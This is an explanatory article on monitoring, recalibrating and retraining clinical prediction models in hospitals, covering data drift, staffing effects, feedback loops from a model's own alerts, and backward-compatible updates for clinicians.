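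The hospital therefore also needs outcomes, which take time to collect. Staff know soon after an emergency visit whether a child was admitted, but a sepsis diagnosis may depend on codes that the hospital assigns at discharge. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks for patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They updated it with the previous 60 days of data to allow for delays in collecting and reporting outcomes. If a hospital counts patients with unknown outcomes as free of the event, its recalibrated risks will be too low.

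It should also decide in advance how large a discrepancy will prompt action. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 20 cases of sepsis among 1,000 patients, chance alone can easily produce anything from 11 to 29. For 10,000 patients and 200 predicted cases, the range is about 172 to 228. A 20% rise in sepsis would stand out in the larger group but not in the smaller one. However, staff should act on a broken data feed the same day.

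### Moving the threshold, recalibrating or retraining

| What the hospital finds | First response |
|---|---|
| Inputs are missing, late or wrongly coded | Repair the data feed, and switch off the model if its outputs are unsafe in the meantime |
| Risks are accurate, but staff can't check all the alerts | Raise the threshold |
| The model still ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
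| The model ranks patients worse than before | Retrain |

This mostly follows Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, who suggest recalibrating the model when predicted and observed risks diverge and retraining it when discrimination or usefulness declines. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review about diabetic kidney disease, also recommends starting with the simplest correction and retraining only if that fails.

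The simplest recalibration uses a new intercept, a, and a new slope, b:

New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The hospital finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to recent patients with known outcomes, using the old log-odds as the only input. If nothing has changed, a is 0 and b is 1. A negative a lowers everyone's predicted risk, and a slope b below 1 makes extreme predictions less extreme.

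Suppose the hospital finds that a = −0.5 and b = 0.8, and the old model gives a patient a 30% risk of sepsis:

1. Her old log-odds are ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.85.
2. Her new log-odds are −0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.85) = −1.18.
3. Her new risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.18) = 0.24, or 24%.

If the threshold is 25%, she no longer triggers an alert. The same correction lowers a risk of 80% to 65% but hardly affects a risk of 5%. Patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

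The hospital could get the same alerts by keeping the old probabilities and moving the threshold, but the "30%" a nurse saw on the screen would still be too high. If the model now overstates risk for younger patients and understates it for older ones, recalibrating it with a single correction for everyone can't fix both errors.

Recalibration estimates only two numbers, whereas retraining may estimate hundreds or more, so recalibration works with much less data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating method was better than leaving the model unchanged. Recalibration did best when updates were most frequent and used the most recent data. Refitting the whole model never did better than recalibration and often needed far more patients to match it.

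### Ten schedules at Perth Children's Hospital

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared nine retraining schedules with no retraining, using data from 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024. The hospital admitted about 20% of the children. The model estimated each child's probability of admission from information available at triage, such as urgency, main complaint, age, previous visits and the nurse's notes. The researchers trained it on the first year of data, then simulated its use week by week over the next five years.

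Their main measure was the difference between the number of beds the model forecast and the number the hospital needed. If three children have admission probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the model forecasts 1.2 beds. If two of them are admitted, the forecast is 0.8 too low. The researchers describe averaging the size of these daily errors, regardless of direction. In their example, forecasts that are 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 beds too low on three days and 3.0 too high on the fourth have an average error of 3.0.

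| Retraining schedule | AUROC | Mean daily bed error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Every two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
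| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

The unretrained model's error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital was admitting about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the 2024 error was about 1.8 beds. Most of the drift began in early 2022, during Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19, and the unretrained model then predicted too few admissions. Its AUROC fell only from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have badly underestimated the problem. Retraining every three years gave the same average AUROC as weekly retraining but more than twice the bed error.

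Results did not worsen steadily as the intervals grew. Mean error was higher with retraining every three months than every six, and higher with retraining every year than every two years. A few very bad periods probably explain the three-month result, because its median error was slightly lower than the six-month one. Luck also matters more when updates are rare, because a model updated only about twice in five years will do much better if one update comes just after a major change instead of just before it.

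Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. They call the monthly schedule "non-inferior" to the weekly one, but they found only that the difference was not statistically significant, which is weaker evidence. Still, the difference was small, at 0.16 of a bed, and the monthly model needed a quarter of the computing. Both schedules needed little computing, since each retraining took about five minutes on four high-end processors.

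The reported errors look too small for the way the study defines them. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.113 with weekly retraining. At that score and 187 visits a day, even a perfectly calibrated model should be off by about 3.7 beds a day on average through chance alone. The reported errors may be smaller because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out before the researchers averaged them. The ranking of the schedules could still be right, but a bed manager shouldn't expect the forecast to be within 2.57 beds on a typical day.

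No clinician or bed manager used the outputs, so the study can't show whether better forecasts would have improved care. It also compared retraining only with leaving the model unchanged, and didn't test monthly recalibration. Recalibration might have fixed much of the problem, because the unretrained model lost far more calibration than discrimination.

A monthly schedule may not suit a sepsis model either. The children's hospital had more than 1,100 admissions a month to train on, but a hospital with 1,000 inpatients a month, 2% of whom develop sepsis, would have only 20 sepsis cases.

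### Separating changes in patients from changes in data systems

The simulation at the general hospital in Perth covered 589,310 visits by adults and children. Williams and colleagues trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years.

| Retraining schedule | AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 0.892 | 4.48 |
| Half-yearly | 0.893 | 4.02 |
| Never | 0.875 | 7.42 |

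Retraining clearly helped, but quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly. The bed error rose over the six years in both retrained models, even as their AUROC improved. One possible reason is that the researchers added new visits to the training data without removing old ones. By the end of 2023, the latest quarter made up about 3% of the data, so the models could adapt only slowly to recent changes.

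The bed errors at the two hospitals aren't directly comparable, because at the general hospital overestimates and underestimates on different days canceled out within each quarter. This explains how the model's error on its training data could be as low as 0.04 beds.

Neither simulation could detect problems that arise when a model moves from stored records to a hospital's live data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied these problems at the University of Michigan, using a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which patients can catch in hospital. They ran the model on live data for 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing clinicians the scores. Later, they ran it again on the same stays, using more complete records from the research database.

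| Patients and data source | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Comparing the top two rows isolates the effect of time, and comparing the bottom two isolates the effect of the data system. Discrimination improved slightly with time and fell by 0.016 with live data, although that fall could be due to chance. The Brier score worsened mostly with time. But only 0.7% of the patients caught the infection, so predicting a risk of zero for everyone would have scored 0.007. The model greatly overstated the risk from the start, so these scores are weak evidence of how a well-calibrated model drifts.

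The researchers also compared the two data sources and found that 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed at least once. Replacing only the live medication history with the version from the research database raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so the team switched to records of drugs that patients had actually received, which are more stable.

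*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes the same problem in a more recent live deployment, where inputs still differed from the stored data after careful matching. Retraining on a research database won't correct such differences, because the new model will learn from the same tidied records. A hospital can avoid this by saving the exact inputs the live model receives and retraining on them.

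### Fixed schedules and triggers

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and doesn't depend on an alarm working, but it may mean updating a model that has nothing wrong with it, or leaving a bad one in use until the next date. A trigger can prompt an update sooner. In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues found that updating when the inputs drifted worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the COVID-19 pandemic. This study was also a simulation on past records, and the researchers accept that other hospitals would need to find their own settings.

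The Toronto results also show that guesses about which changes matter are unreliable. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, used to detect heart damage, without causing detectable drift. At another hospital, doctors began ordering two other blood tests less often, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients, including those with respiratory disease.

The trigger method that failed on heart-rhythm data did well on simulated data in the same experiment. It retrained the model 30 times, 15% as often as the daily schedule, and its predictions were almost as good. A trigger based on inputs can therefore save a lot of work, but it still needs regular checks of outcomes alongside it.

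Scheduling checks instead of retraining is probably most sensible. A hospital could compare predictions with outcomes every month, or every quarter if events are rare, and check sooner if the inputs or the number of alerts change sharply. It would release an updated model only if the update did better than the current model on recent patients whose data neither was trained on. Known changes, such as a new laboratory test or discharge policy, should also prompt a check. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar trigger based on bed error, but with monthly retraining as a possible minimum.

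### Risks of retraining too often

Frequent updates can make a good model worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patients whose event rate stayed constant. Every updating method left the model less well calibrated than if it had not been updated, presumably because the updates responded to chance variation. Updating did help when the event rate changed.

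Small samples make this problem worse. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a model refitted only to a small set of new patients may overfit, learning quirks of those patients that don't apply to others. Using more years of data reduces that risk but brings back outdated patterns. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a compromise for patients with COVID-19, in which the researchers updated their models using the most recent 2,000 patients. Neural networks can also lose what they learned from earlier patients, as happened in Toronto when a model was trained for too long on new data and overfit.

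Retraining can also build faulty data into the model. During the Michigan study, a fault in the feed that tracks patients' admissions and transfers delayed some live data between mid-December and February. A model retrained automatically on that data could have learned from the fault. Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to notice. At the second hospital in the German study, recorded delirium rose as staff tried harder to recognize it, so the researchers excluded the earlier years from training. Changes in staffing, or in care prompted by the model's own alerts, can distort the data similarly.

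Even with clean data, a patient's predicted risk can change from one version of a model to the next when the patient has not changed. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reports a simulation with 1,000 versions of a model, each trained on a different sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk for one group of patients ranged mostly from 10% to 30%, depending on the sample, and predictions for individuals are often even less stable. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* gives the example of a family doctor who considers prescribing a statin when a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. One version of the model may put the patient just above that threshold while many equally reasonable versions put them below it.

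With a large sample, this instability mainly affects patients close to the threshold. A hospital can measure it before an update by retraining the model on many random resamples of the same data and counting how often each patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* provides a method and software for estimating how many patients an update needs to predict individual risks precisely enough.

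### Continuous retraining in live use

Few published accounts describe hospitals continuously retraining a model used in patient care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes one of the closest examples, an imaging model called VIOLA-AI. Radiologists send new scans to an annotation program and correct the labels and outlines, and the platform uses the corrected cases to retrain the model in close to real time. The guide credits the model's improvement partly to this disciplined human oversight and discourages retraining without it.

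That arrangement suits images, because a radiologist can often find the right answer by looking again. A sepsis label takes longer to correct, because it may depend on test results and the patient's response to treatment over several days.

Other hospital teams have described more limited steps. Faust, at the Mayo Clinic, describes a platform for monitoring a model's performance in daily use. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* reports that the COVID-19 pandemic changed how long emergency patients waited for a bed. The researchers trained new models on data from after the outbreak and adjusted the forecasts for the changing waits. The new forecasts were more accurate than those from the usual method, a six-week rolling average.

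## Accounting for staffing changes and for the model's own effects

Hospital records depend not only on the patients but also on which staff were working, how busy they were and, once a model is in use, how staff responded to its outputs. A model retrained on recent records can therefore pick up changes in staffing, or the effects of its own earlier version, as if they were changes in disease.

### How staff shape the inputs

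Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* that a hospital nurse enters about one value a minute in a patient chart, on average. They warn that a gap in one patient's record may have nothing to do with that patient. If someone's heart stops in the next room, the nurse may spend an hour there and record nothing about anyone else.

Missing measurements can change a prediction. Simple early warning scores add points for abnormal vital signs, and nurses who calculate them often give a missing value zero points. A patient whose breathing rate nobody measured can then look healthier than she is.

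The effect of low staffing seems to be real but small. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) followed 32 wards at an English hospital for three years. Staff missed 17.1% of scheduled observations, and 44% of those due on the sickest patients. Each extra hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with 1.7% fewer missed observations. A ward that lost one of its usual 4.75 hours would therefore go from missing 17.1% to missing about 17.4%. The study covered only one hospital and could adjust only partly for other causes. However, *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* lists several other studies that link staffing or shift length to how completely and promptly staff record observations.

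Policy changes can probably shift the data more than an ordinary staff shortage. *EHR Documentation Frequency Changes Across the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) found that nurses at a US academic hospital recorded more as demand rose, then significantly less when the hospital relaxed its rules. The drop was largest in charts unrelated to how ill the patient was. Rossetti and colleagues give the example of a burst pipe that moves cancer patients to another ward for two months. A model that identifies cancer patients by their ward would misclassify them until they moved back.

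Triage scores depend on judgment as well. The admission model at Perth Children's Hospital used the urgency category nurses assigned on arrival. Suppose experienced nurses class 20% of children as urgent, but a group of more cautious new nurses class 30% of similar children that way. The model would forecast more admissions even though the children were no sicker. Retraining would lower the risk the model assigns to "urgent", but that risk would be too low once the new nurses gained experience.

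Test orders are the clearest case. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, and if the order is one of the model's inputs, the score can rise before the result is back. Yang and colleagues call this a predictive shortcut. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to published results for models that used the full record.

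Developers usually check that a model doesn't use information from after the moment of prediction. A lactate order passes because it is already in the record. Removing orders from the inputs doesn't fully remove the influence of a doctor's concern, since a worried doctor may also ask for more frequent blood pressure readings.

The shortcut matters most when staff are inexperienced. If a new doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders nothing, the score may stay low for a patient who needs an alert. A hospital can test for this by measuring accuracy only on predictions made before the first relevant order. The early Epic sepsis model failed this test, and the updated one passed. The hospital could also compare results between day and night shifts, or between wards with more and fewer junior doctors.

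### Models built on nurses' recording patterns

Some developers deliberately use this dependence on staff. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes the reasoning behind CONCERN, an early warning system. Nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and write more comments, sometimes before the vital signs change, but other staff rarely read those entries.

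*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information the recording pattern contains, using records from 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 US hospitals. Patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest averaged 37.5 heart rate entries in the period studied, compared with 24.7 for the others. A model that used only the number of entries had an AUROC of 0.67, the same as a standard vital-sign score. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.71.

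In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to receive CONCERN's score or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the score and 0.95% on units without it, which NEJM Journal Watch translates into one death avoided for every 250 patients.

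The model was trained on data from 2015 to 2019, and the trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022, when hospitals were badly short of staff. So the score was still useful when nurses were under much more strain than those who produced the training data. But because the trial compared units with and without the score, it can't show whether the score was less accurate than it would have been with normal staffing. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists the effect of differences in nursing practice among the team's planned evaluations.

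### Evidence from staff turnover

There is little direct evidence on turnover, and the best study is about operating room schedules, not diagnosis. In *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, Jiao and Kannampallil (2024) trained a model on four months of anesthesia records from four hospitals in St. Louis. They then ran it on 62,142 procedures without showing anyone the outputs, over ten months that included the yearly changeover of trainees.

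The model's average error was 27.2 minutes, compared with 51.7 for the scheduled duration. The ratio between the two errors showed no measurable decline in performance. The published confidence interval for the weekly trend starts at the estimate, so it is probably a misprint. The model's own error also changed little, which matters because the ratio could hide a problem if the changeover made both forecasts worse. That error was 27.6 minutes in the last four months, which implies about 26.9 in the first six. A second model, trained on data from May to July, had an error of 27.4 minutes over the same last four months, so newer data hardly helped.

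This is reassuring for models like this one, which got much of its accuracy from signs that an operation was ending, such as the patient starting to breathe unaided. Those signs don't depend much on who is in the room. A sepsis model that uses test orders might be affected more by new doctors. Because nobody saw the model's outputs, the study can't show whether the new trainees would have relied on them differently.

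Staffing data may arrive too late for a model to use. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling model built at the University of Pennsylvania that uses only information available at least a day before surgery. The hospital doesn't assign nurses, residents and anesthesia staff until the night before, so the model couldn't include them. It did include the surgeon's number of cases in the previous 90 days, which captures part of the team's experience. The hospital retrains the model at regular intervals, but retraining can't account for an unusually junior team the next day.

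### A different staff mix with the same model

Staffing also changes how people use the outputs. In an invented example, novices and experienced staff equally often meet cases where the output is wrong but they would have been right alone. Novices follow the output in 40% of these cases and experienced staff in 20%.

| Share of novices | Calculation | Average over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% | 26% |
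| 60% | 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% | 32% |

With 500 tempting cases a year, the change in staff would add 30 errors. The model's AUROC, calibration and number of alerts could all stay the same, so a hospital that monitored only the model would miss the problem. Retraining wouldn't fix it unless the new version made fewer of the errors that novices follow.

To catch it, the hospital has to repeat its reliance test when the staff changes substantially, for example after the yearly intake of new doctors. It can then separate the effect of the staff mix from changes in behavior. If the new test finds an average of 35% instead of the expected 32%, the mix accounts for six points of the nine-point increase. The other three come from at least one group relying on the tool differently, perhaps because of heavier workloads or a new display.

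If the hospital has scores from tests that staff took without AI, it should group staff by those scores instead of by years in practice. It should also track under-reliance, because clinicians on a short-staffed night shift may dismiss correct alerts more often.

### How a model changes its own training data

A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs change care and data from that care are used to build the next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such loops are common in medical diagnostics but less so in weather prediction, because forecasts don't affect the weather.

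Suppose 100 patients look the same to a model, and each has a 30% risk of septic shock without early treatment. Treatment halves the risk. These numbers are invented too.

1. The model correctly gives all 100 patients a risk of 30%, above the alert threshold of 20%. The alerts reach staff in time for 80 of them.
2. Staff treat those 80, and 12 of them (15%) develop shock. So do 6 of the 20 untreated patients (30%).
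3. The record now shows 18 events among 100 patients, instead of the 30 that would have happened without treatment.
4. The hospital retrains the model on this record, and the new version gives similar patients a risk of 18%.
5. Because 18% is below the threshold, the next 100 patients trigger no alerts. If staff treat none of them, 30 develop shock.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in this position as a victim of its own success. The model was right, but after step 3 it seems to overstate the risk by two-thirds because the treatment worked. A hospital that only compared predictions with outcomes would mistakenly recalibrate it downward, and would do so sooner if it retrained the model frequently.

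The size of the distortion depends on how often staff act on the outputs:

Learned risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction in risk from treatment)

| Response to the 80 alerts | Patients treated | Events | Risk the next version learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff act on all of them | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| Staff act on half | 40 | 24 | 24% |
| Staff ignore them | 0 | 30 | 30% |

If clinicians ignore the alerts, the model's effects don't distort the data, but 12 more patients develop shock. Acting on a correct alert isn't over-reliance, so even ideal use of the tool distorts the data.

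Over-reliance makes the next version more harmful. Suppose staff would notice and treat 40 of the 100 patients without any alert. If they still do so after the alerts stop, 24 patients develop shock. If they take the missing alerts as reassurance and treat nobody, 30 do. The data collected in that second case would also show the full 30% risk, so another retraining might bring the alerts back, and the model could alternate between alerting and not alerting.

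### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look right. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. She doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for patients like her, even if ECMO has improved.

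Adding invented survival rates shows what clinicians' reliance does here. Say 40% of these patients survive with ECMO and 4% without it. If doctors follow the model every time, 4 in 100 survive, and the next version is even more pessimistic. If they override it for 25 of the 100, then 10 of those 25 survive and so do 3 of the other 75. The next version learns a survival chance of 13%, which is above the cutoff, and patients like these become eligible again. Over-reliance would have hidden the evidence that the model was wrong. (In practice doctors would probably override it for the strongest candidates, which would make ECMO look better than it is for the rest.)

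*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a loop of this kind outside medicine. The model started out unbiased, but its decisions raised or lowered the probability of the outcome by 20%. After repeated retraining, it predicted the altered outcomes instead of the original ones, and its errors stopped growing only after about 10,000 time steps.

A single tool can produce both kinds of loop. CONCERN's developers trained it to predict deterioration, defined as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a rapid response call or a transfer to intensive care. In the trial by Rossetti and colleagues, the risk of death fell by 35.6% on units where staff saw the score, but the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care rose by 24.9%. If the team retrained the model on data from those units, prevented deaths would make some correct warnings look like false alarms, while transfers prompted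 by the score would count as correct predictions. A high score might also lead nurses to check the patient more often, which could raise the score further.

These risks follow from how the tools work, but published measurements of a hospital model getting worse through its own feedback loop are hard to find. This is partly because few hospitals keep the data needed to detect such a loop.

### Remedies and their costs

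The hospital needs to record each output, the model version that produced it, whether anyone saw it, and what treatment followed and when. In the septic shock example, this record would show that 80 of the 100 patients received treatment, so the 18% may be misleading. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and the model seems to be getting less accurate, the reason may be that the treatment is working.

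This is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it. But linking alerts to treatments takes some work, and the record can't show what would have happened without the alert. Buyers may have to ask vendors for this information, because TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model affects its performance.

**Modeling the untreated risk.** A model can estimate what would happen under a particular treatment plan, including no treatment, instead of learning what happened on average. One method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. In the example, 20 of the 100 patients went untreated, so each counts five times. Their 6 events become 30, and the model recovers the true risk of 30%.

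The method works only if the untreated patients resemble the treated ones in every relevant way that the record doesn't capture. Suppose instead that nurses left 20 patients untreated because they looked well, and only 3 of them developed shock. The weighted estimate would be 15%, half the true figure. If staff had treated all 100, there would be no untreated patients to learn from. Balcarcel and colleagues add that these models need detailed data, ideally from randomized trials, and can be too demanding to run in real time.

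A hospital can withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients or wards and use their data to retrain the model. Because the choice is random, this group should be similar to the patients whose clinicians see the output. The 37 units that didn't see CONCERN's score provide this kind of data. Clinicians still treat the patients they are worried about, so the retrained model estimates risk under usual care rather than risk without treatment. Risk under usual care is probably more useful for deciding whether an alert is worth sending.

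Withholding alerts puts patients at risk. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 correctly calibrated alerts a year for patients like those in the example and withholds 5% of them. If staff noticed none of the 100 patients themselves, 15 more would develop shock, and the estimate of the patients' risk would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points. Withholding alerts is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether a tool helps, and would be hard to justify after a trial has found fewer deaths, as CONCERN's did.

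Randomizing whole wards or hospitals avoids treating neighboring patients differently, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Running a new model silently before launch, as in the St. Louis study, is cheaper. It gives the hospital data that the new model hasn't influenced, but these data will become outdated as patients and treatments change.

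**Review by ward staff.** Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, has used regular review to improve models that predict discharge, death and intensive care needs. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot in which four senior physicians at the main hospital went through their patients every week and wrote a comment on each prediction. When the model gave a high chance of discharge to someone who wasn't ready to leave, the physicians noted the reason, and the technical team looked for a way to include it in the model.

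The reviews changed both the inputs and the alerts. The team had collected only the latest agitation score each day, but began collecting all of them so that the model could detect a patient getting better or worse. After three months, staff asked for more discharge alerts and accepted that more would be wrong. The team lowered the threshold, which raised the share of discharges flagged from 60% to 75% and reduced the share of alerts that were correct from 70% to 62%. It also trained a separate model for each hospital, because the main hospital's model did badly at three others that coded departments and services differently.

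Ward staff can spot a new charting rule or a change in who orders tests long before it shows up in outcomes. But weekly comments take up physicians' time, and four volunteers who helped develop a tool may not use it the way a new resident would. Hartford also didn't design the reviews to prevent feedback loops, which its discharge model could easily create. If a green "ready to leave" alert prompts staff to send a patient home sooner, their action makes the prediction come true.

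A reviewer can note that an alert hurried a discharge, but can't know how long the patient would otherwise have stayed, so Na and colleagues compared hospital units. Between early 2021 and early 2023, the average stay rose from 4.96 to 5.85 days on 12 units that had not fully adopted the tool, and from 4.76 to 4.98 days on 15 units that had. The rise was 0.67 days smaller on the units that had fully adopted it, which suggests that the tool was changing the outcome it predicts, although the units weren't randomly assigned. A hospital using such a tool should also track readmissions, because a model trained on earlier and earlier discharges could look accurate even if patients were going home too soon.

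## Releasing a retrained model to clinicians who know the old one

Clinicians who use a tool every day learn where they can trust it and check its outputs less closely there. An update can be more accurate on average and still fail in those cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but, without her knowing, makes mistakes on elderly patients.

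This could harm patients. Suppose the old version is wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor catches 40 of these errors because they concern younger patients, for whom she checks the model's output carefully. The new version is wrong for only 20 of 1,000, but all 20 are elderly and she catches none of the errors. Her wrong decisions double from 10 to 20, although the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

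An update is compatible with the old version to the extent that it stays right where the old version was right.

### The experiment behind the idea

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of AI updates on paid online workers. Each worker judged whether 150 objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The right answers were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could only learn to recognize the cases Marvin got wrong, such as every blue square.

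Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first half of the game, and then the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, the new version made errors only where the old one had, for example on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For another group, it made errors on objects that the old version had judged correctly. The compatible update improved workers' results, but the incompatible one left them worse off than if Marvin had never changed.

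The payments help explain why. A worker who knows exactly when the old version is wrong accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations and earns $3.20. If the new version's 15 errors all fall among the 20 objects she already avoids, she still earns $3.20 without learning anything new. In the worst case, all 15 fall among the 80 she accepts, and she earns 20 cents (65 × 4 − 15 × 16).

The size of this loss depends on the payments the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict the loss on a ward. But the workers saw the result of every decision immediately, which should have helped them adapt. Clinicians often wait longer to learn outcomes, so they could keep an outdated habit for longer.

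### Two measures of compatibility

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, compare two measures. The first comes from Bansal and colleagues and counts patients. It requires a threshold that divides patients into those the model labels high-risk and those it labels low-risk:

Backwards trust compatibility = patients both versions label correctly ÷ patients the old version labels correctly

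The second counts pairs of one patient who has the event and one who doesn't, as the AUROC does:

Rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions order correctly ÷ pairs the old version orders correctly

In their example, there are 11 patients and 30 such pairs.

| | Patients labeled correctly | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9 of 11 | 26 of 30 |
| New version | 10 of 11 | 28 of 30 |
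| Both versions | 8 | 25 |
| Compatibility | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 | 25 ÷ 26 = 0.96 |

The new version corrects both of the old version's labeling errors and three of its four ordering errors. But it mislabels one patient and misorders one pair that the old version got right.

The first measure suits an alert that fires at a fixed threshold, because a nurse who relies on the alert notices whether it fires. The second suits a worklist, where staff start with the highest-risk patients and get as far as time allows. The first measure can change a lot with the threshold. Ötles and colleagues give an example in which two versions of a model both rank every patient perfectly, but the first measure can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on where the new threshold is set. A hospital should therefore calculate it at the threshold it plans to use.

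The two versions' AUROCs limit how low rank-based compatibility can be. If the new AUROC is at least as high as the old one, and both are above 0.5, then:

Lowest possible rank-based compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

An update that raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 can still reverse up to about 19% of the pairs that the old version ordered correctly. Out of 100 pairs, the old version orders 80 correctly and the new version gets 15 wrong. If all 15 are among those 80, the new version orders only 65 of the 80 correctly.

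The same reasoning applies to labels and helps interpret an alarming result from Bansal and colleagues. They trained a model to predict hospital deaths on 200 patients, then a new version on 5,000. The AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version was right in only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. If the new version was at least as accurate overall, the old one can have been right in no more than 62.5% of cases. When both versions are 90% accurate, the new one must be right in at least 89% of the cases the old one got right. A hospital that updates a good model should therefore see far less disruption, though the remaining cases, up to 11%, could still include many of the patients who matter most.

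Neither measure has an agreed passing score. Ötles and colleagues say nobody yet knows what counts as an excellent value, and they did not test how their measure relates to what clinicians expect from a model.

### Rewarding compatibility during training

Ordinary retraining brings predicted probabilities closer to the outcomes and takes no account of the old version. Ötles and colleagues add a penalty for incompatibility to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

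Training loss = α × prediction error + (1 − α) × (1 − approximate rank-based compatibility)

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary training, and lower values give more weight to compatibility. The formula uses an approximation because the exact count of correctly ordered pairs jumps whenever two patients swap places, and standard training methods work only with a quantity that changes smoothly. Each pair therefore contributes a value that ranges from close to 0 if the model's order is clearly wrong, through 0.5 if the two patients tie, to close to 1 if the order is right by a wide margin.

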